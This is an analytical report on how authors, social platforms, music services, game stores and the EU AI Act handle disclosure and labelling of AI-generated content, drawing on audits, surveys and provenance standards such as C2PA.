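A structured form could make disclosures more informative. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) tested an online form called DAISY on 31 academics. Each chose a paper they had helped to write and wrote an AI disclosure for it unaided. They then used DAISY, which asked how much AI had helped with each of six activities, such as coding or drafting, and generated a statement they could edit.

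Ahmetoglu and colleagues checked each statement for six details, including the tool's name, where in the paper the author had used it, and how much. The unaided statements contained 1.90 of the six on average, the generated ones 4.42 and the edited ones 4.19. Sixteen percent of the unaided statements specified where AI was used, compared with 81% of the generated ones. Participants rated their comfort with submitting the unaided statement at 6.68 out of 10 and the edited one at 8.00. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that giving more detail made them less comfortable.

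Some of this improvement was inevitable, since DAISY prompts users for the missing details and inserts some standard wording itself. Everyone also used it second, after already thinking about their AI use once. More importantly, Ahmetoglu and colleagues told all the participants to write a disclosure, so the study can't show whether a form would lead authors to disclose AI use they would otherwise not mention.

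The disclosure form may help authors who don't realise they have something to disclose. One participant initially thought no disclosure was necessary, but decided while completing the form that AI translation and advanced grammar tools counted. Sixteen of the 31 participants had never written an AI disclosure before, though 25 said they used AI often or very often.

### Why authors keep quiet

Many authors don't know when the rule applies. In an Oxford University Press survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use (Heaton, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 2026). Wiley, for example, requires disclosure if AI "substantially edits" any part of a manuscript but exempts basic spelling and grammar help (*Generative AI in Publishing*, 2026). A chatbot asked to correct grammar may rewrite half the sentences, and the author then has to decide whether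 those edits were substantial.

Other authors think help with language needs no mention. One professor told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that "it would never cross my mind to declare that", then remembered using AI to come up with titles. Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents also gave language editing a low rating. But 87% of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing, so this view is far from universal.

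Authors may also worry that reviewers will score a well-written manuscript lower if they admit to AI help, since journals don't explain how they evaluate disclosures (Matsubara 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*). At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that disclosed AI use were more common among those rejected or withdrawn before review. That doesn't show that disclosure caused the rejections, because weaker manuscripts may contain more AI text. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found that AACR journals also rejected a larger share of manuscripts in which a detector found AI text, even though most AACR authors who used AI apparently hadn't disclosed it.

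Finally, hardly anyone checks. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, said, "We simply have to trust authors to be honest." As with newspaper articles, a detector's flag doesn't show how much AI contributed, so a flagged author can claim to have used it only for grammar help, which is exempt. The vague threshold confuses honest authors and gives dishonest ones an excuse, so there is almost no chance of proving that someone broke the rule.

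Without checks, silence is safer for an author who fears that disclosure would do any harm. Confusion probably explains much of the remaining silence. The available data can't separate fear from confusion, because evasive and confused authors both leave the disclosure blank. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning authors at submission to either a yes-or-no question or a list of specific uses. If the list produced many more disclosures, confusion would be the more likely explanation.

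### Stricter rules, few penalties

Publishers have mainly responded by clarifying their rules. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines after the survey, and PLOS Medicine (2026) explained its publisher's revised AI policies in an editorial on 2 December. Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" and to retract papers more quickly when their AI use is clearly improper. According to Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn calls hiding AI use "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest.

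Nair reports that COPE's August 2025 guidelines allow journals to impose a severe penalty, retraction, for undisclosed AI involvement. But the threat of retraction deters few people if editors can seldom prove a breach. None of these studies compared disclosure before and after a journal began punishing authors. Even minor breaches seem to go uncorrected. *Eurosurveillance* requires authors to name the version of any AI tool they used, but Sarachaga and Steffens found in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Authors and Reviewers* that only 13 of the 70 who disclosed AI use did so.

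The closest evidence on stricter rules comes from the AACR, which banned peer reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Detections of AI text in reviewers' reports fell that quarter, then resumed their steady rise, reaching 4.8% of reports in 2024. Authors' disclosure rates have been rising, while Twitter influencers' rates barely improved in seven years. The rate at the JAMA Network more than tripled in about two years, but AI use was also growing quickly, so the share of AI users who disclose may have risen much less.

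## Social platforms: provenance records, watermarks and missing labels

Journal editors mostly have to take an author's word about AI use, but social platforms can sometimes recognise AI pictures and videos without the uploader's help. Many AI tools now put machine-readable marks in their output, and a platform that finds one can add a label itself. This works only if the tool writes the mark, the mark survives until upload, and the platform checks for it and shows people the result.

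### One image, from the generator to the feed

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down the street. Google's Gemini marked its image with ordinary metadata, a signed C2PA record, a visible logo and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

The signed record follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. As C2PA explains, the generator lists statements about the file, including whether an AI system created it. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data that would change if even one pixel did. The generator adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a secret digital key.

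To check the image, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a trusted list. If every check passes, a trusted signer made those statements about this exact file, and nobody has altered the file or the statements since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the statements are true or that the picture's caption is accurate. If Gahan had photographed his paid camel riders with a signing camera, the signature would have been valid even though the scene was staged. The recorded history can also have gaps. Suppose someone crops a signed picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, then saves it in one that does. The second program's signature covers the cropped picture, although the record has no entry for the crop.

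Provenance records are also easy to lose, because anyone can delete one and a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata (LeeYouk 2026, *Unspectacular Feed*). A watermark is harder to lose. It consists of tiny changes the generator makes to the pixels, which people can't see but a matching detector can find, so it may survive a screenshot. Under the C2PA standard, a watermark can also help software find a copy of a deleted record online.

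But further manipulation can make a watermark unreadable, and a platform needs the right detector to find it. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

The platform may also remove the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded those they could. Most of the original marks had disappeared, except the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. A labelled picture saved from one platform may therefore have no C2PA record when someone posts it on another. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files.

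All four platforms labelled everything Gemini had made. OpenAI's image also had a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, yet TikTok didn't label it, while Instagram and X did. Viewers may also miss the labels that platforms add. In a larger collection of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

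### How often platforms add the label

Indicator published its first audit of these labels in October 2025. Over three weeks, it posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos that it had made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA data more consistently. The table compares the March results with those of Rijsbosch and colleagues.

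| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (videos only) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Many of the failures in March occurred because platforms couldn't read the marks that some generators used. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's AI marked its images with an ordinary metadata tag instead of a C2PA record. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not that tag, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of the C2PA record. Each platform therefore missed one of the three generators, which would produce a score of 67% if all three supplied equal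 numbers of posts.

Instagram apparently read the tag but not C2PA records, so it missed content from Google and OpenAI. Meta, its owner, sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC recommends that every generator write both the tag and a C2PA record. Doing so would probably have prevented many of these failures.

Indicator reported that the device used for uploading also affected the result. This may be because a phone app and a web browser convert the same file differently before sending it. A platform can also read the provenance record and still show users nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes used C2PA data only internally.

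Instagram's score rose from 14% in March to 82% in September. The two tests used different generators, and Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded only 17 files to Instagram, all from one account. But the difference is large, and Instagram labelled Google's and OpenAI's files in September, so Meta has probably started reading marks that it previously ignored.

All these tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 ordinary public posts for signs of AI or other manipulation. They found 400 of the posts by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 of those 400 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic fabrications that a viewer could mistake for genuine recordings. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The 33% figure may also be too high, because the researchers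 counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication and so probably missed the most convincing ones.

This sample contained about two unlabelled deepfakes for every labelled one. On a rough estimate from the German experiment, the ratio would have to reach about eight to one before mistaken trust in the unlabelled deepfakes cancelled out the added doubt about the labelled ones. By that estimate, even these incomplete labels made people more sceptical of deepfakes overall.

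### Photographers against "Made with AI"

Platforms can also label too much. In May 2024, Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI", relying on marks that other companies' software wrote into the files. Editing programs could add such a mark even when a photographer had used AI only for a small correction. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites a test in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label.

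Photographers objected that the label made real photographs look like AI creations. Meta acknowledged that labels on lightly edited content had surprised many creators in its own account for Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info" but kept applying the label to the same pictures. Two months later it said it would move the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Wholly AI-generated pictures kept the visible label.

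Meta describes the same arrangement in its help pages. If a file is marked as modified by AI, the post has no label, and viewers have to open the options menu to learn about the edit. This is fairer to a photographer who used AI to adjust colours, but "modified" can also include much larger changes. If Contreras had used generative fill to remove his colleague's camera and posted the result on Instagram, viewers might have found out only by opening the menu.

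The visible label therefore covered less after the change. Meta made this change deliberately, after complaints from people whose posts it was labelling, whereas the shift in the dot experiments was gradual.

*Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes continued mistakes in September 2026. Users reported AI labels on photographs they had edited with the background remover in Canva, a design program, while some AI-generated images had no label. These complaints don't show how common such errors are, but they help explain why a platform might prefer a less conspicuous label.

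### Nine definitions on forty platforms

Platforms also disagree about what counts as AI-generated. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Only nine explicitly defined AI-generated content or related concepts. LeeYouk cited this finding in November 2026 when calling for clearer criteria. Some platforms may have added definitions since mid-2025.

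Platforms' definitions of AI-generated content conflict. TikTok's covers anything "generated or modified" by machine learning, while the art site Pixiv's covers only work made entirely or mostly by AI. A photograph with an AI-cleaned background would be AI-generated under TikTok's definition but not under Pixiv's.

Platforms that require disclosure do so for different reasons. Six, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, mainly want to stop realistic content from misleading people, so they exempt cartoons and minor edits. DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv want to distinguish human creative work from machine work, so their rules depend more on how much of the work AI did than on how realistic it looks. OnlyFans and Pixabay require disclosure of all AI-generated content. The same picture may therefore require disclosure on some sites but not on others.

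Gao and colleagues found only five platforms that described penalties for repeatedly failing to disclose, beyond adding the missing label. Just two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal an AI label on their human-made work.

Clear definitions might not be enough, because people willing to disclose AI use can still describe it inaccurately. LeeYouk gave 15 creators an AI-generated picture of an airstrike, told them how it had been made, and asked them to describe the AI use in a detailed form. Nine chose "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup", although the picture had no sound. Only six marked nearly the whole image as AI-generated. A platform that only counted completed forms would still have recorded full compliance. The creators were role-playing with an unfamiliar system, so they might do better with their own work.

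In an earlier interview for the same project, a creator who made posts for an Instagram magazine described using generative fill to fit pictures into a layout. The creator considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it. They also worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. A more precise label might reduce that fear, but only if viewers read it.

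### Signing genuine photographs instead

People who want to deceive can also evade AI labels by choosing a tool that adds no mark or by removing the mark afterwards. Camera makers and other C2PA members offer an alternative in which the camera signs a genuine photograph when it is taken. The signature provides proof, which the 1994 icon for unmanipulated pictures did not.

C2PA (2024) listed Leica, Sony and Nikon among the companies that had implemented its standard. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a signature at capture and can check whether the subject was three-dimensional, which helps catch people who cheat by photographing an AI image on a screen. As of December 2026, it covers still pictures but not video.

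Some phones are starting to offer similar records. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the second assurance level in C2PA's certification programme, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*. Gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) reports that Apple has also become involved in authenticity efforts. Instagram now labels content "Captured with a camera" when it can verify the origin, including pictures with minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026).

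Camera signatures would leave out people with older phones and cameras, and all photographs taken before the technology existed. They would not help painters or illustrators prove that their work is human-made. A photographer with a signing camera could still lose the record by using an editing program that doesn't support it or posting to a platform that strips it. Witnesses to abuses may worry that a signature will identify them. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a person's name, and C2PA describes how a human rights group could remove identifying details before publishing footage. The witness would still need a suitable device.

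C2PA says it does not intend to create a "two-tier media ecosystem" in which people trust unsigned content less. Whether people do trust it less depends largely on how many genuine photographs have signatures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed contains 500 genuine photographs and 500 realistic AI images, and that only genuine photographs have camera signatures. If 10% of the genuine photographs have them, 450 genuine photographs and 500 AI images are unsigned. An unsigned picture then has a 47% chance of being genuine, slightly below the 50% for the whole feed. If 90% have them, only 50 genuine photographs are unsigned and the chance falls to 9%.

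Viewers would therefore be right to become suspicious of unsigned pictures once most cameras add signatures, whatever C2PA intends. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without its records. That suspicion would make fakes less convincing, but it would also make honest people without signing cameras harder to believe. A witness with a cheap phone would be worse off than today, when a missing signature means very little.

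### Whether the labels are eroding

The evidence suggests that AI labels on social platforms were never fully in place but have become more common since 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok search results and under a quarter of that on Instagram. In their own 2026 sample, 58% of AI-generated or computer-rendered posts had a platform label or another visible disclosure. The samples differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but both of Indicator's audits and the September upload test also suggest that labeling has improved.

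Software now adds a larger share of the labels. Creators added most of the labels in the 2025 audit, but only about 40% of those that Rijsbosch and colleagues later found on Instagram and TikTok. Many creators may see no need to disclose if the platform will do it for them, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they have become less honest. But a rise in automatic labels is weak evidence of a stronger disclosure norm, because a label can appear on a post whose creator never intended to disclose anything, and it may disappear if the next AI tool omits the mark.

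On 2 December 2026 Instagram shifted more responsibility for disclosing AI content back to creators. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that creators must now disclose realistic AI video, audio and images, the last of which Meta's help pages had previously exempted. Instagram will stop recommending a post if it detects undisclosed AI content that needs a label, and may restrict accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Cartoons and minor edits remain exempt.

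The new policy makes the rule clearer and raises the penalty for hiding AI use (S in the decision rule). Instagram also promises that a label won't in itself reduce a post's reach, which removes one possible part of the label penalty (L), though viewers may still scroll past labelled posts. But a creator caught without a label can regain eligibility for recommendations by adding one. A first-time offender therefore loses reach only until they add the label, so the threat to repeat offenders probably matters more.

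In Wu and colleagues' model, a profit-seeking platform eventually stops fining creators for hidden AI use. Meta has so far moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because it fears losing users' trust or because new laws require more transparency. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce its policy effectively, given how much AI content already fills its platforms.

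The chance of exposure (p) remains the main problem. Instagram admits that its systems can't identify every AI-generated post, and they will find files with intact marks most easily. The policy may therefore work better on careless creators than on people who deliberately remove the marks. Instagram has also started warning users before they publish a file that contains signs of AI use. This will remind honest creators to add a label, but it will also alert dishonest ones to a mark they haven't removed.

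## Music services, game stores and picture libraries: ban, tag or admit

Instagram's new penalty limits how many people see a post, but music services and game stores can refuse to carry a work at all. They fall between curated and open spaces because they accept work from almost anyone but decide what to sell, what to recommend and what information to show beside it. Some have banned AI work, some detect and tag it themselves, and others ask makers to disclose it.

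### Bandcamp's ban

On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp announced a ban on music "generated wholly" or in "substantial part" by AI, and on any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles, according to MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*. Fans use Bandcamp to buy music and merchandise directly from musicians, and the company's statement, reprinted in FlowingData's *Bandcamp bans generative AI music* (2026), presents the ban as protecting the connection between artists and fans.

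Musicians can still use some AI, but they can't tell from "substantial part" how much. The law firm CMS points out that software already corrects singers' pitch and isolates vocals in ordinary productions. Bandcamp's staff therefore have to make the same kind of judgement as contest juries deciding whether toning is "excessive".

Bandcamp asks listeners to report suspected AI music and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone, according to The Decoder's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music*. CMS doubts that this will work well, citing a study in which 97% of participants could not recognise AI music. The figure matches a November 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, in which participants heard two AI songs and one real one, and only 3% succeeded in telling them apart. If success meant classifying all three correctly, random guessing would have succeeded one time in eight,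 so participants apparently had misleading ideas about what AI music sounds like. Listeners' reports will probably miss convincing AI tracks and wrongly flag some human musicians, who may find it hard to prove that their music isn't AI-generated.

### Deezer's detector

Deezer has run its own AI detector on incoming music since early 2025. The software looks for signatures that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in their output, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer has labelled fully AI-generated music since June 2025, and it also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists.

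AI uploads have risen quickly. Deezer was receiving about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The table shows the company's later figures, including those in Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

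| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Over 65,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

These figures imply that other uploads stayed at very roughly 90,000 a day. If Deezer had merely become better at recognising AI music, the number of apparently human tracks should have fallen, so most of the increase seems to be real.

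People play very little of this music. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its catalogue. If 85% were fake, genuine listening to AI tracks made up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Fraudsters use bots to play their own tracks and collect royalties. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, explains that this leaves less for everyone else because the royalty pool is finite.

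That may not reflect listeners' preferences, because Deezer stops recommending these tracks once it detects them, so few people would come across them anyway. The company also licenses its detector to others, so it has an interest in showing that AI music is a problem. A service that recommended AI and human music equally would test demand more fairly.

Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. In July 2026 it also began deleting fully AI-generated tracks that fraudsters had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Musicians who don't use fake plays can therefore keep an AI track on the service if people listen to it, but Deezer labels the track and doesn't recommend it.

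The detector's main advantage is that it works even if uploaders are dishonest, but its coverage is narrow. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect. Mistakes could also matter at this scale, since an error rate of only 0.1% would mislabel about 90 of the roughly 90,000 human-made tracks uploaded each day.

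Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would display AI credits supplied by record labels and distributors. Unlike Deezer's label, these credits can distinguish an AI-generated voice from AI help with mixing, but fraudsters have no reason to fill them in.

### Steam asks the developer

Steam, Valve's PC game store, also relies on developers to disclose AI use, but Valve checks their answers. It introduced the requirement in January 2024 as part of a questionnaire that developers must complete before a game can go on sale. Steam publishes much of each answer on the game's store page.

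An early version of Valve's *Content Survey* divides AI content into "pre-generated" content, such as art, sound and code that developers made with AI tools during development, and "live-generated" content, which AI creates while someone plays the game. Developers who use live generation must describe the safeguards that stop it from producing illegal material, and Valve does not accept live-generated sexual content for adults.

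In January 2026 Valve narrowed the rule. Efficiency gains from tools such as coding assistants are not the focus of its current guidance, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). The rule concerns AI content that ships with the game and that players see, hear or read, such as artwork, sound, story and translations. The change made the norm clearer but reduced its coverage, much as Meta did when it moved the label for AI-edited photographs into a menu. Almost half of the game workers in an industry survey disagreed with the change, according to *Game Developers Want Stronger AI Disclosure Rules on Steam, Survey Shows* (2026).

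Valve's reviewers compare the developer's answers with the game and its store page before release. On 3 November 2026 Valve confirmed that they check whether developers have properly disclosed AI use. The early version of the questionnaire's instructions sets no specific penalty for hiding AI use. The immediate risk for a developer who does so is a delayed release, and players can report the game once it is out.

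### Half of new games disclose AI use

The database site SteamDB counts games with a disclosure, and GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it, but Steam's slop problem* published SteamDB's totals on 1 December 2026.

| Year of release | Games released | Games disclosing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

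A separate community count, reported in CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026), put the share of new Steam releases disclosing AI use at 49.9% in October 2026, up from 1.7% in January 2024. Earlier that year, the data blogger fragwyz had projected in *Three years of AI on Steam* that the share would reach half in 2027 or 2028.

The share could be rising because more developers use AI, because more of those who use it disclose it, or both. But the October figure sets a minimum for compliance. Even if every game released that month contained AI content, about half of the developers who should have disclosed it did. If only 70% of the games contained any, compliance would be about 71%. The equivalent estimates for newspapers and scholarly journals were around 3%.

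Some developers disclose more than the rule requires, which would make this minimum slightly too high. The remake of *Tomb Raider* has a disclosure, although its developer, Crystal Dynamics, says AI only helped its teams develop ideas and that all finished content is "human-crafted". *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* argues that the game therefore didn't need one.

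Other developers disclosed AI use late. fragwyz checked archived store pages and found that 22% of the AI games with significant revenue had added the disclosure after release, one of them 20 months later. These additions clustered around Valve's January 2026 rewrite of the disclosure rule. Some of the games may have gained AI content in an update, but the timing suggests that the narrower, clearer rule led more developers to comply.

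Steam's compliance is probably higher than the journals' partly because Valve reviews games before selling them, whereas journal editors generally trust authors. Players can also see AI artwork for themselves. Most developers have little to lose by disclosing. By fragwyz's rough estimate, the median game with any reviews earns about $300, so a label that halved its sales would cost the developer about $150.

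### Will the tag lose its meaning?

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, wrote in November 2025 that AI tags make no sense for game stores because nearly all future games will involve AI. Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* that in June 2026 Sweeney called Valve's disclosure requirement irresponsible and compared the tag to a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed. Epic runs a competing store, which had no comparable disclosure in November 2025.

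An uninformative tag can't drive buyers away, so the two objections can't both be right at the same time. But the tag could hurt developers now and become uninformative once nearly every game has one.

Near-universal AI use would also make a missing tag less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 525 of 1,000 new games contain AI content and 95% of their developers disclose it. About 26 games then have undisclosed AI content, which is 5% of the 501 untagged games. If 950 games contain AI content and the disclosure rate stays at 95%, about 48 have undisclosed AI content. Only 50 games are free of AI, so nearly half of the untagged games contain it. A buyer who avoids AI can then no longer rely on a missing tag, even though developers disclose at the same rate as before.

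The best answer to Sweeney is to make the disclosure more specific. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* describes *Android Who Dreams of Stars*, whose developer used AI for the artwork, sound, story, translations and store images. With a yes-or-no tag, it gets the same label as the *Tomb Raider* remake, but players can see how different the games are by reading the two disclosures. The tracker in We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorts these texts into 18 categories. Two-dimensional images appear in 65.6% of released games with a disclosure and live generation in 2.2%, so the categories would still distinguish games even if all of them used some AI.

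This depends on developers writing useful disclosures. Among 400 commercially unsuccessful AI games, fragwyz found that 35% had a disclosure of ten words or fewer. More successful games had longer disclosures, but their developers more often played down the AI's role with words such as "assist" or "supplementary".

Supporters of the tag also reply that buyers are entitled to know about AI use whether or not it is common. The composer Joris de Man says that gamers have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index. In the industry survey, 88.4% of game workers wanted mandatory disclosure for all generative AI use. These views come mostly from people who make games, but there is at least some demand from players too, since one developer has built a tool that hides AI-assisted games from Steam's search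 results, as GamesRadar+'s *As Epic Games CEO Tim Sweeney blasts Valve over Steam AI disclosures* reports.

### What disclosure costs a game

Sweeney is probably right that games with an AI disclosure do worse, but it is unclear how much of the difference the tag causes. Ross Burton, an analyst at Game Oracle, studied 9,879 paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025. He linked AI disclosure to about 53% fewer reviews and more negative ones, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam*. Review counts are a proxy for sales figures, which Valve doesn't generally publish.

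The comparison by fragwyz similarly found that AI games reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games released in the same month, and that the ratio hadn't improved in two years. If part of the gap is a penalty for carrying the AI label, that penalty has not faded as AI games have become more common.

But developers who use AI to make a game quickly and cheaply may produce a worse game, which would sell badly with or without a tag. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* notes that the findings don't prove players are avoiding AI, and adds that the risk seems greatest for established studios with an existing audience. The late disclosures offer a better test because researchers could track the same game's sales before and after its tag appeared, which would hold its quality constant, and compare them with the sales of similar games that were never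 tagged.

An AI tag clearly doesn't ruin a popular game's sales. Games with AI disclosures, including *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *Stellaris*, earned an estimated $660 million on Steam in 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*. Award juries can be harsher than buyers. The Indie Game Awards withdrew its Game of the Year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* after the developer confirmed using some generative AI.

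### Do bans and "human-made" marks attract buyers?

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 80% of 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Only 41% of the streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45% a year earlier, and 61% would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Many people who want labels therefore don't intend to use them to avoid AI music.

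Deezer's repeated survey also gives some evidence on whether people become more accepting of AI as they use it more. In one year, the share of respondents who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 percentage points, to 84%, while the share who feared a loss of creativity in music rose by three points, to 67%. In the United States, the share who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points, to 37%. A year is short, and these questions measure opinions rather than reactions to a label, but the results show no sign that the label penalty for music is disappearing.

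Survey answers may not match what listeners do. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, while 74% of the surveyed streaming users thought they had none. A single track was enough to count, and these were different groups of people, but many listeners evidently don't notice AI music when nobody labels it. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that removes such tracks from search results. The number of subscribers who turn it on will be better evidence of demand for it than any survey.

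The accounts of Bandcamp's ban include no sales or traffic figures, so it is unknown whether the ban brought in buyers or musicians. Among picture libraries, Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures from contributors in September 2022, citing legal risks, while Adobe Stock began accepting them that December if contributors labelled them. The two companies also differ in their prices and customers, so comparing their sales would not isolate the effect of the rules. A business that licenses a picture for an advertisement may also care more about a copyright claim than about whether a person made the picture.

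Even less evidence supports "human-made" marks. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books that relies on the author's own declaration. LeeYouk's interviews with two creators and four social media viewers found concerns that such credits are ambiguous and that people would use them strategically. If buyers pay more for human work, an unchecked mark will most attract makers who want the higher price without doing the work themselves.

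## Labelling laws: what they require, whom they exempt and how they are enforced

Valve can require disclosure only for games sold in its own store, Steam. Since 2025, several governments have required AI labels by law across whole markets. The European Union's AI Act does so in Article 50, whose last grace period ended on 2 December 2026.

### The toolmaker's duty and the publisher's duty

Article 50 divides its obligations between providers, the companies that offer AI tools under their own names, and deployers, the people and organisations that use those tools professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper whose reporters draft articles with it is a deployer.

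A provider must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text its tool produces, and must give people a way to detect that mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the method must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The interoperability requirement addresses the problem LinkedIn and Pinterest had when they couldn't read some generators' marks. Providers don't have to keep a full editing history, and one technique is enough if it meets all four requirements.

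A deployer must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to see or hear the label when they first encounter the content, so neither the provider's hidden mark nor a notice "hidden under layers of menu options" is enough. A business that posts a deepfake on Instagram can therefore rely on the platform's label only if viewers can see it without opening a menu.

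The deployer's duty leaves out much of what people see on social media. Someone who makes deepfakes privately and shares them online doesn't have to label them unless they regularly earn money this way, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Platforms that only carry other people's posts aren't deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve providers' marks, but Article 50 doesn't require it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent deepfake labels as one possible measure.

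### What applied in August and what applied in December

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had extended the deadline for existing AI tools to comply with the marking duty. The extension didn't cover the labels that deployers must add.

| Tool or content | What the law requires |
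|---|---|
| AI tool first marketed on or after 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks from the start |
| AI tool marketed before 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks by 2 December 2026 |
| Deepfake made on or after 2 August 2026 | A visible or audible label |
| Deepfake made before 2 August 2026 | No label |
| Public-interest text published on or after 2 August 2026 | A label unless an exemption applies, even if AI wrote the text earlier |

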